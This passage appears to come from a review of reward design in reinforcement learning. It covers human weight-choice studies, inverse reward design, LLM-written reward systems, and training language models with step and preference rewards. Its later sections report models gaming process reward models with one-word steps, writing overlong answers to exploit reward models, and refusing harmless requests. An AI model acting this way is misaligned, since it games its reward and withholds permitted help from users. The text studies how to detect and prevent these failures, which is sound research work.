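Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They report results for three detectors on five test sets. Each detector had at least one set on which it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

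The insulin task raises a different problem, because people may disagree about which reward is the true one. Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, so they treated a reward based only on health risk as the faulty proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does the reverse, using health risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy. A component list could include both, but someone would still have to decide how much health a given saving is worth.

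### Four numbers for a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose reward weights for a task on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry.

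The participants had to assign one number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. In effect, the reward was a weighted sum of four components, each equal to 1 in its own state and 0 otherwise. Weights of 0, 0, 1 and 1 reproduce the goal exactly, so any failure came from the participants' choice of weights.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed to do the task in at least one layout of the grid. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when the two were as far apart as possible.

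One participant chose rewards of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The flaw appears when the rewards are averaged over time. An agent that stays beside the water is hungry but seldom thirsty, and it earns about 0.45 per step. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth between food and water earns about 0.61 per step, so the agent is better off eating. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives. Going back and forth then earns only about 0.38 per step, so the best policy is to stay by the water and go hungry.

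Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave them rewards to match. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would be in each state. The ranking in this example is sensible, since being only hungry is better than being hungry and thirsty. But 0.5 points per step is too much for a state where the agent can stay almost indefinitely.

### Weights that suit one learning algorithm

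Booth and colleagues also found that good weights for one learner could be bad for another. They tested 5,196 sets of weights with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked them by how well the resulting agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates), the new rankings barely correlated with the old one, scoring between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

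They then compared how four algorithms ranked 107 rewards that participants had tried. The closest match between any two algorithms' rankings was only 0.25. Averaged over 30 runs, one reward produced about 139,000 well-fed steps out of a possible million with DDQN and about 15,000 with A2C.

The participants' choices seemed to have the same problem. Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, and retrained agents on all of their rewards using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that produced about 138,000 well-fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that produced about 1,000.

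The 68% may be somewhat too high, because a difference of 20,000 steps in a million was enough to count, each average came from only ten runs, and every participant had several chances to cross the threshold. The low correlations are stronger evidence and suggest that a component family does not have one best set of weights that a designer can find once and reuse. In the foraging game, weights from the same prepared set lowered QMIX's average return on the 10×10 board and raised MAPPO's.

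Almost all participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward. Among the 107 rewards, that plain reward was the best for both PPO and A2C.

### Whether readability helped

Defenders of readable rewards can reply that Knox and colleagues found these errors by reading the reward functions, without having to train a car. A term for lane position is easy to recognise as shaping, and a collision penalty of 10 looks suspicious next to 5 points for every tenth of a second. A reviewer could not have seen either problem if the reward had been a neural network.

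This is a real benefit, but it came only after the rewards had got past their authors and the reviewers at respected conferences and journals. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one described its task completely, and they had to write to the authors about the others. The time limit at the intersection shows why such details matter. In the experiment by Booth and colleagues, participants could see all four of their numbers, yet most still misjudged what an agent would do.

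A reviewer can do the most revealing check without readable code, by running the reward program on one recording of a crash and one of a parked car and comparing the scores. This works just as well for a free-form program. Readability helps more with the next step, finding the weight responsible for a wrong ranking. It also makes omissions easier to notice. Anyone can see that a list of five terms leaves out passenger comfort, but a reviewer would have to read all of a long program to establish the same thing.

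Later researchers have tried to make checking depend less on a careful reader. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no general method for validating driving rewards other than these sanity checks, some of which it judged impractical to apply by hand to complex traffic. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a partial solution. The designer writes the reward as a small state machine, and software checks it against rules such as "reduce the comfort reward when acceleration exceeds 80% of its maximum". If the reward breaks a rule, the designer gets a counterexample before training begins.

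Other tools look for situations where the weights fail. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an algorithm searches for road scenes that would help a designer correct the reward. In one such scene, the current weights led the car to crash on a road with only two other cars. A designer who tested only scenes that looked difficult would probably have missed it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's, but the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences are inaccurate.

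All these methods examine a reward that somebody has already written. A short list of components makes the reward easier to examine, but it doesn't prevent the mistake or ensure that anyone looks for it. Hand-written rewards with serious faults are still in use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on a benchmark's rewards for humanoid walking and crawling, and that human raters found all nine unnatural. Hand-scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. The only raters were two of the study's own authors, but few people would accept rocking in place as walking.

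### Lava that the designer forgot

Careful weighting cannot help with an outcome that no component measures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also describes a simulated robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate reward for the patient's preferences.

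*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for an agent to allow for such omissions. The agent treats the written weights as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as the goal itself. Designers usually choose weights that work in the particular environments they have in mind, so the weights are informative about what the designer wants in those environments but may be uninformative elsewhere.

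They express this as a probability. If w* are the true weights and w the written ones, then

P(w given w*) is proportional to exp(β × J),

where J is the average true return of the behaviour that w would produce in the training environment. A large β means that the designer rarely chooses weights that work badly there. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to reason backwards, from the weights it has received to the true weights that might lie behind them.

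Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target, and never thinks about lava. Reaching the target adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.1. The robot is later used on a map where the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight. The written reward gives lava a weight of 0, but the training map had no lava, so any other weight would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot has no reason to favour one value over another.

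| Possible true weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 0, as written | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally chooses the direct route. A robot that averages over the three possibilities does too, because that route's average return is still 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case return, which is the detour.

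The same method can protect against some reward hacking. In another test, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain during training, so the designer could have put the weight on either. On the new map, some squares registered as the target on only one sensor. A robot that took the reward literally could go to such a square, but the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both.

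In these first tests, the robot had a component for lava or a pair of sensors that gave conflicting readings of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then removed the lava component and gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, the cautious robot still mostly avoided lava. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the designer weighted those labels, every method did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, and sometimes labelled it "target".

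Named labels such as dirt and grass make a reward easy to inspect, but turning measurements into labels can discard the evidence that a square is unfamiliar. The 50 raw measurements kept that evidence, but a person reading their weights would have learned very little.

The method has other limits, several of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The calculations require solving a planning problem many times. The tests used small grids with simulated designers.

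The experiment by Booth and colleagues offers mixed support for the assumption about designers. Many participants chose weights that worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one, which fits the assumption. But 17% chose weights that failed even in the easy layout. Participants also shared a systematic error, ranking states one at a time, whereas the method treats mistakes as independent.

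Later work used more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm infers one set of true weights from all of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. Neither approach can supply a missing component. If every component has the same value on lava as on dirt, the robot cannot tell the two surfaces apart, however cautiously it interprets the weights.

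## Systems in which a language model writes the components and a search sets the weights

Several systems let a language model write components that a fixed list lacks, but limit other choices, such as how the components combine or what sets their weights. On average, these systems have trained better agents than Eureka with the same number of training runs. But a weighted sum restricts very little once the model can write the components, because a single component with a weight of 1 can contain any reward program.

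### One component for each requirement

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers*, designed an early system of this kind for tasks with several goals. They tested it on simulated underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors. The vehicles must avoid collisions, stay inside an area, reach sensors before their data overflows and save energy. The system works as follows:

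1. The user states the requirements as measurable targets where possible, such as zero collisions.
2. GPT-4o writes one reward component for each requirement.
3. The system tests each component separately. A language model reads the training log and answers yes or no to whether the component meets its requirement.
4. If the answer is no, GPT-4o acts as a "reward critic". It lists possible causes, rereads the environment's code and rewrites the component.
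5. GPT-4o estimates the typical size of each component and proposes five sets of weights that bring them to a similar scale.
6. After each round of training, GPT-4o proposes five new sets, with larger changes if a requirement is still far from being met.

Testing components separately can catch errors that no reweighting would fix. Xie and colleagues deliberately reversed the collision penalty, so that it rewarded vehicles for getting too close to each other. The critic corrected it after one round of feedback. A baseline modelled on Eureka, which revised the whole reward at once, changed only the weights, even when told in the prompt that the code contained errors. A designer limited to non-negative weights could at best have removed the faulty component by setting its weight to zero.

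A component that passes its test alone can still fail when combined with others. Vehicles that stay still don't collide, so a collision penalty could pass its test even if the vehicles can't avoid each other while working.

The weight search recovered from large errors in the starting weights. When one weight started 100 times too high, the system needed an average of 3.7 rounds to meet the user's requirements. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues), a later version, started with a weight 500 times too high and needed an average of 5.2 rounds with GPT-4o and 8.6 with the smaller GPT-4o mini. The first average comes from three repeats and the other two from five each, all on one task. The studies do not report task scores for the Eureka-style baseline, so they can't show whether the structure improved or worsened the trained vehicles' performance.

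### Separating the code from the numbers

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, let a language model write the components but gave the job of tuning their numbers to a conventional search algorithm. Their system, URDP, repeats these steps:

1. The language model DeepSeek-V3 writes 16 reward programs, each made of named components.
2. URDP gives each component an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the share of programs that contain a near copy of it. A speed term that appears in 12 of the 16 programs scores 0.25.
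3. If several programs are nearly identical, URDP keeps one at random and discards the rest.
4. Bayesian optimisation tunes the numbers in each remaining program. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which values to try next. Every attempt requires a training run.
5. DeepSeek-V3 reads the results and revises the components, with instructions to leave the numbers alone.

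The uncertainty score measures agreement among the 16 programs, not correctness, so a faulty component looks reliable if most of them misread the same variable. Unusual components were often useful. When Yang and colleagues removed the components with scores above 0.9 from rewards for three tasks, performance fell by 19%, 83% and 51%.

URDP does not require a weighted sum. In one printed reward for turning an object in a robot hand, the search changed only constants inside the two components and left their weights at 0.7 and 0.3. In an earlier version, the search tuned two constants, one of which the code never used. The score rose from 0.93 to 1.17 (the human-written reward scores 1) after the other constant changed from 1 to 1.11. Because that change is so small, some of the gain may be luck.

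(A later system by Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar split but tunes each component against its own objective before recombining them.)

### What the separation gained

Yang and colleagues tested URDP on the 29 tasks from the Eureka study and six robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill2 benchmark. They compared it with Eureka twice, first giving both the same number of training runs and then giving Eureka more. The averages below come from their results for individual tasks, with the average number of training runs in brackets.

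| Tasks | Eureka, same number of runs | Eureka, more runs | URDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 single-robot tasks (human reward = 1) | 1.60 (39) | 3.28 (69) | 3.37 (39) |
| 20 tasks with two robot hands, success rate | 47% (58) | 67% (80) | 68% (58) |
| 6 ManiSkill2 tasks, success rate | 45% (32) | 79% (99) | 79% (32) |

With equal budgets, URDP performed far better than Eureka. With more runs, Eureka almost matched it in all three groups. Separating the writing of components from the search for weights therefore saved a lot of computing time, but there is little sign that it found rewards that a free-form search could not.

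The first row also depends heavily on the cabinet task, which inflated the averages in the RF-Agent study too. With the same number of runs, URDP scored 17.1 on that task and Eureka scored 4.8. Without the cabinet task, URDP averages 1.65 and Eureka averages 1.20.

URDP seems to have saved runs partly because the language model was bad at tuning numbers. In one Eureka search for the hand-turning task, the model changed only two constants over four rounds, raising one of them from 5 to 50, and the score fell from 1.05 to 0.96. In 75% of the cases where a Eureka search got worse on the single-robot tasks, the model had changed only the numbers. When Yang and colleagues had the language model tune the numbers in URDP, it did worse than Bayesian optimisation. However, the model they used, DeepSeek-V3, dates from 2024, and newer models may need less help.

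### A pool of reusable components

In a search like Eureka's, a good component can disappear when the program that contains it scores badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, address this by storing components in a pool that lasts for the whole search. Every reward is a weighted sum of at most five components from the pool. The system, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash analyses the task and specifies four to six components, giving each a name, inputs and a purpose. It then writes their code.
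2. The system creates three versions of the pool, builds a reward from each and trains an agent on it.
3. It discards any version whose agent scored well below the best so far and merges the others. If two components have the same name, it keeps the one from the version that scored higher. If every version fails, it returns to the previous pool.
4. The language model compares the results with the best earlier ones, then adds, deletes, modifies or rewrites components.

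Each search takes 27 training runs over nine rounds. Liu and colleagues ran three searches per task, or 81 runs, and kept the best reward. Eureka used 80 runs.

MLREF calculates each component's weight from two scores that count equally, rather than testing different weights for the same components. One score reflects the language model's assessment of the component. The other reflects the correlation between the component's value and the agent's task performance during training. For two components with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, this second score would be about 0.98 and 0.02 respectively, before smoothing across rounds.

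This could offer some protection against reward hacking, because a component that keeps rising while performance falls would get a low correlation score. But the language model's rating counts just as much, so the component could keep about half its weight if that rating stayed high. The protection also comes only after a training run and depends on a sound measure of performance. Pan and colleagues found that agents could exploit even proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward.

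Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent, the tree-search system that also writes free-form code.

| Tasks | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 single-robot tasks (human reward = 1) | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| 10 tasks with two robot hands, success rate | 66% | 65% | 71% |

MLREF had the best average in both groups, but it did best on only four of the seven single-robot tasks and two of the ten two-handed tasks. A free-form method did best on the other 11. On a task where the hands pick up an object and place it in a container, Eureka succeeded 71% of the time and MLREF 48%. The cabinet task again inflates the averages in the first row, which are roughly 1.9, 2.0 and 2.3 without it.

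To find out which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated three of the tasks.

| Version | Average performance relative to full MLREF |
|---|---|
| No pool, so the model writes a whole reward each time | 73% |
| Language model sets the weights alone | 64% |
| No written analysis before revisions | 53% |
| Older language model (GPT-4o) | 41% |

Nearly all of the performance lost by removing the pool was in block stacking, where success fell from 31% to 9%. The full system's results on that task had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between training runs. On the other two tasks, the version without a pool reached 92% and 100% of the full system's performance. The evidence that the pool helps is therefore weak. The choice of language model mattered more than any part of the system's structure.

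### A role that checks the balance

*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) improved on the same baselines without restricting how components combine. It stores the five best complete reward programs and uses one language model in three roles. The Explorer proposes unusual rewards, the Evolver combines parts of two stored programs, and the Guardian makes cautious changes to the best one.

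The Guardian looks for components that dominate the total reward or barely change during training, and rescales them. Its instructions also include preventing reward hacking. On a hand-turning task, its rewards averaged 18.8, compared with 4.9 for the Explorer's, though the Guardian has the advantage of starting from the best reward so far. Removing the Guardian substantially reduced performance on another hand-turning task. Chang and colleagues measured only task performance, so their results don't show whether the Guardian prevented any reward hacking.

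On six single-robot tasks, R²E averaged 2.49 times the human score, against 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. All three used the same language model and number of training runs. Like MLREF, R²E keeps good results from earlier rounds, so this memory may explain part of MLREF's advantage over Eureka.

When Chang and colleagues increased the pool of stored programs from five to 16, the average speed of a four-legged robot fell from 7.3 to 3.8, and the success rate for opening a pen fell from 90% to 56%. They attribute this to weaker programs entering the pool and serving as starting points for new ones. These programs were complete rewards, but a growing pool of components could have a similar problem.

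### When the name and the code disagree

Readable names are useful only if they match the code. Chang and colleagues print the reward that R²E produced for a task where two robot hands lift a pot by its handles. The reward is a weighted sum of six named components. According to a comment in the code, one of them, `efficiency_bonus`, discourages unnecessary hand movement after the robot grasps the pot. But its `hand_movement` variable is the sum of each hand's distance from its handle, which doesn't measure how the hands move.

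Another component, `symmetry_bonus`, is supposed to encourage a balanced two-handed grasp. It depends only on the difference between the two distances, so the robot earns the full bonus when both hands are equally far away. The table shows the weighted reward per step from these two components and from `reward_grasp`, which rewards closeness to the handles.

| Position of the hands | `reward_grasp` | `efficiency_bonus` | `symmetry_bonus` |
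|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 units from their handles | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Left hand on its handle, right hand 0.5 units away | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Both on the handles, keeping still | 1.300 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Both on the handles, shaking the pot | 1.300 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The efficiency bonus is the same whether the hands keep still or shake the pot, so it is in effect a second reward for being close to the handles. The symmetry bonus discourages the robot from reaching for one handle first, because doing so cuts the total from these three components from 0.5 to about 0.035. R²E still had the highest success rate on this task, so the mislabelled components did not prevent learning. But raising the weight on `efficiency_bonus` to get calmer movement would not work.

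The URDP examples have similar problems. In a reward for a running humanoid, `sustained_speed_reward` depends only on the current speed, so each step of a brief sprint scores as well as a step of steady running at the same speed. In a reward for turning an object, `distance_reward` measures an angle. The same reward function also adds a bonus of 100 points, far more than any other term, whenever the object is close to the target angle. The program leaves this bonus out of its list of components, so a reviewer who read only the list would miss it.

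In MLREF, component names can become less accurate over time. The language model can change a component's code without changing its description. It can also rewrite both, but it is instructed to keep the old name so that the component is easier to track. A component can therefore keep its original name even after its purpose has changed completely.

### Who checks what a component means

Someone who writes the components by hand can check each formula once. None of the systems in this section requires a person to read the generated components, and they use different substitutes for this check.

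| System | What it restricts | What checks the components | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERFSL | One component per requirement, combined with weights | A language model judges an agent trained on each component alone | Rounds needed to meet the user's requirements |
| URDP | The language model does not tune the numbers | Agreement between samples, then a task metric | Task performance and training runs |
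| MLREF | A weighted sum of at most five components | The language model's opinion and correlation with task performance | Task performance |
| R²E | Only some coding choices, such as which operations to use | The Guardian's review, then a task metric | Task performance |

None of the researchers measured how often agents hacked their rewards. High task performance rules out the worst cases, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task, but an agent can still behave in ways the metric misses. The instructions for the kettle task, for instance, are to pour water, but the metric checks only the spout's position. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, try to reduce such mismatches by having a second language model reconcile the task description with the code that defines success.

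Another check ignores the components' names and looks at how the reward scores actual behaviour. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) applies this check in a racing game. A language model writes the components and their weights, and a model that can process video compares pairs of trained agents. In later rounds, the system scores the recorded driving with each new reward and trains agents only on the rewards that agree best with those comparisons. A similar test could expose the pot-lifting robot's symmetry bonus if the recordings included a robot reaching for one handle first. The video model's preferences are still a proxy for what people want.

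### What a growing list adds

Components written by a language model can express rewards that a weighted sum of simple terms cannot. R²E's first reward for lifting the pot had three components. One of them awarded up to 0.5 points per step for keeping the pot still, wherever it was, so the robot could earn these points by leaving the pot alone. Agents trained on this reward never succeeded. The Explorer then added a condition inside the component so that stillness counted only near the goal. The chair-pushing reward needed the same kind of condition, and changing the weights could not have added it.

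But the Explorer also added `reward_upward`, which rewards upward speed while the pot is below its goal height and subtracts nothing when the pot comes down. The same flaw sent the bicycle in circles. Under the final reward, a robot that shook the pot up and down, spending half its time rising at the maximum rewarded speed, would earn 0.42 points per step from this component. Holding the pot still at the goal earns much more, about 2.9 points per step from the components for position and stability. Shaking the pot would earn more if the weight on `reward_upward` were seven times as large.

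MLREF could easily produce components with the same flaw. Its instructions suggest rewards based on progress and call for non-negative weights on the grounds that every component gives positive feedback. This allows the progress-only bonus from the grid experiments, since none of these systems requires the potential form.

A longer list of components gives the search more bad rewards to choose from, although it doesn't remove any good ones, because the designer can give a new component a weight of zero. MLREF could choose five components from a pool of six in six ways and from a pool of 12 in 792 ways, but a search has only 27 training runs. The limit of five components per reward restricts how many an agent could exploit at once, but a single flawed component can be enough for reward hacking.

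Researchers have not yet measured whether reward hacking becomes more common as a pool of components grows. MLREF already tracks the value of every component and the agent's task performance throughout training, which is most of the data such a test would need. A component whose value kept rising while performance stalled or fell would be a warning sign, and researchers could count how often this happened with pools of different sizes.

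## Training language models: step rewards, named terms and what gets exploited

In the systems so far, a language model may write the reward or choose its weights, but a different agent trains on that reward. A language model can also be the agent. Its state is the prompt plus the text it has written so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode ends when it finishes its response. The reward usually arrives only at the end, for example when a program checks the answer to a maths problem. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that researchers almost never discount this reward.

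This reward is as sparse as the one in DoorKey, and researchers have tried to make it denser in similar ways. Their results help separate restrictions on how much reward a model can collect from restrictions on what the reward measures.

### Points for every step

A process reward model is a second language model that reads a solution and scores each step from 0 to 1 for whether the reasoning so far is correct. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added these scores to the reward for a correct answer.

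The scorer's training data was labelled automatically. A language model wrote eight continuations from the end of each step, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. The label therefore shows whether the problem can still be solved from that point, not whether the step helped to solve it. A pointless step can easily be labelled correct because it doesn't make the problem harder to solve.

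They then used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It learned to write many short steps, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. In one printed solution, the opening steps were phrases such as "Establish formula" and scored above 0.9. Near the end, the steps "ready" and "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13. No score was negative, so even these steps added to the solution's return, which totalled 146.

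In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 points and each step up to 1. Six pointless steps scoring 0.9 each were therefore worth 5.4 points, more than solving the problem. Small rewards outweighed the main one in the same way in MiniGrid, where agents kept walking in circles.

### Clipping the scores or taking differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit the total. Write sₖ for the score of step k in a solution with K steps.

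Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0).

A good step then earns nothing and a bad one loses points, so adding steps can never raise the total.

The difference method, which they call Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two.

The second-to-last step earns its own score, and the last step earns nothing because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The rewards sum to s₁, the score of the first step, because the other scores cancel.

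The table applies both methods to four invented solutions, with η = 0.7. It leaves out the reward for a correct answer.

| Solution | Raw scores | Clipping | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four good steps, each scoring 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus ten pointless steps scoring 0.9 | 12.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus ten pointless steps scoring 0.6 | 9.6 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Four steps, with a bad third step scoring 0.2 | 2.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

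The difference method gives all four solutions the same total, but training can still identify the bad step. The rewards from the third step onward add up to 0.2 in the last row and 0.9 in the first.

The cancellation resembles potential-based shaping, where the leftover term is the potential of the starting state. The agent cannot influence that term, but a language model chooses its first step and so can influence the first score. With a correct answer worth 5 points, raising the first score by 0.2 is worth as much as raising the chance of a correct answer by 4 percentage points. The method therefore limits the incentive to write steps that the scorer rates highly, but does not remove it.

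Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores, after the first of five epochs | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and differences | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, with clipping followed by differences | 31.4% |

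Training with raw step scores left the model worse at maths than before. The two methods repaired that damage, but even together they improved on the model's result without step scores by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

A more interpretable remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for each step. Gao and colleagues tested it on artificial solutions padded with repeated or meaningless steps, and these could still earn a higher return than the correct solution. If the scorer gives a pointless step 0.6, for example, a penalty of 0.1 per step still leaves a gain of 0.5.

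Yang and colleagues describe another fix, from Cheng and colleagues, that values a step by the lowest future reward instead of the sum of future rewards. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum, so padding brings no benefit.

These methods work by changing how the scorer's scores add up. The scorer itself is still a neural network that nobody can read as a list of terms, and it still gives points to steps with no content.

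### Limiting the range of an opaque score

Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Developers therefore train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and it gives each new response one overall score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, left such a score as opaque as before and restricted its range. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

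They propose two principles. The reward should have an upper and a lower limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward, compares the score r of a new response with the score r_ref of a reference response to the same prompt:

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

If the two scores are equal, the reward is 0.5. A lead of 1 raises it to 0.73 and a lead of 3 to 0.95, but it can never exceed 1. Under the usual modelling assumptions, the reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response.

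Suppose a good answer scores 3 points above the reference, and a long, repetitive answer that exploits the reward model scores 10 points above it. Switching to the repetitive answer gains the model 7 points on the original scale, but less than 0.05 after the transformation. The repetitive answer still has the higher reward, because the formula never changes the order of two responses with the same reference. But training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and that penalty can easily outweigh a gain of 0.05.

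Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, another small model from 2024, with several methods. DeepSeek-V3, a language model acting as judge, compared the responses with those Gemma2-2B gave before reinforcement learning. The win rates in the table are corrected for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Training reward | Win rate | Average length of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 899 |
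| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0% | 3,096 |
| Quality score with the effect of length removed (ODIN) | 0% | 3,672 |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1,207 |

With the unmodified score, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell, which is direct evidence of reward hacking. Preference as Reward prevented this collapse and improved on the starting model.

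The clipped score probably failed because its limits move. As the model finds ways to raise its scores, the running average rises, and so does the upper limit. Rescaling also uses running values, but the rescaled score always stays between 0 and 1.

The ODIN result is more relevant to restricting what a reward measures. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks response length and one that should be independent of it, and uses only the second as the reward. This removes length, which models are known to exploit, but in this test ODIN produced the longest responses and won no comparisons. One training setup is not enough to judge ODIN in general, and its quality score is still opaque, so this did not test a complete list of readable components. But the result shows that removing one known exploit from an otherwise unrestricted reward can leave many others.

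Some of the benefit of Preference as Reward may come from steadier learning. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict returns, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Preference as Reward helped less when Fu and colleagues used GRPO, which has no critic. They interpret this as evidence that stabilising the critic is an important part of the method's benefit.

### Finding readable features after training

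*IR³* (February 2026) brings readable terms back, but only after a model has finished training. Its method tries to work out what the model learned to pursue, split that into features, and suppress the ones linked to hacking. It has four stages:

1. **Reconstruct the reward.** The researchers collect responses to the same prompts from the model before and after reinforcement learning. A new network sees one response from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to give the trained model's response the highest score.
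2. **Split it into features.** A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites complicated internal signals as a few active features at a time, breaks the reconstructed reward into a weighted sum. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.
3. **Identify the suspicious features.** The researchers supply about 100 to 500 examples of known hacking. The method flags any feature that adds unusually large amounts of reward to these examples.
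4. **Retrain the model.** The new reward leaves out the flagged features, subtracts points for them or limits their total.

The third stage uses a simple test. For each feature, it calculates

(average contribution in hacked examples − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

and flags the feature if the result is above 2 and the average contribution in hacked examples is positive. Suppose "repeats the question" normally adds 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 in hacked examples. It scores 3, so the method flags it. A feature for helpfulness might add 1.5 normally and 1.6 in hacked examples, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It scores only 0.2 and stays, even though it adds more reward overall.

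The method flagged 22 features for a model that had learned to write overlong answers. Eight related to wordy elaboration, six to repetition, five to unnecessary caveats and three to padding with lists. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19 features, including some related to standard refusal phrases and hedging.

*IR³* measures hacking in three ways. In an artificial setting, it treats a known reward as the true one and measures how much the model has exploited the proxy by the gap between the two. It measures overlong answers by how often a response is both longer and worse than an alternative, and overcaution by how often the model refuses harmless requests. The last column below shows whether the model still refuses harmful ones.

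| Training | True reward | Gap between proxy and true reward | Longer and worse | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 42% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 32% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Flagged features left out | 4.21 | 0.62 | 21% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 16% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
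| Flagged features limited | 4.35 | 0.45 | 15% | 8.8% | 90.9% |

Penalising the features reduced the gap by 78%. The proxy reward fell from 5.38 to 4.79 while the true reward rose, as expected if the lost points came from hacking. Leaving the features out instead reduced the gap by 67%, so most of the benefit came from no longer rewarding them.

*IR³* reports that the repair reduces the original model's capabilities by no more than 3%. It also reports scores on a general knowledge test and a maths test that differ by less than one point, but these come from models trained on the full reconstructed reward, before the repair. They show that the reconstruction preserved the model's abilities, but they don't measure the effect of suppressing the flagged features.

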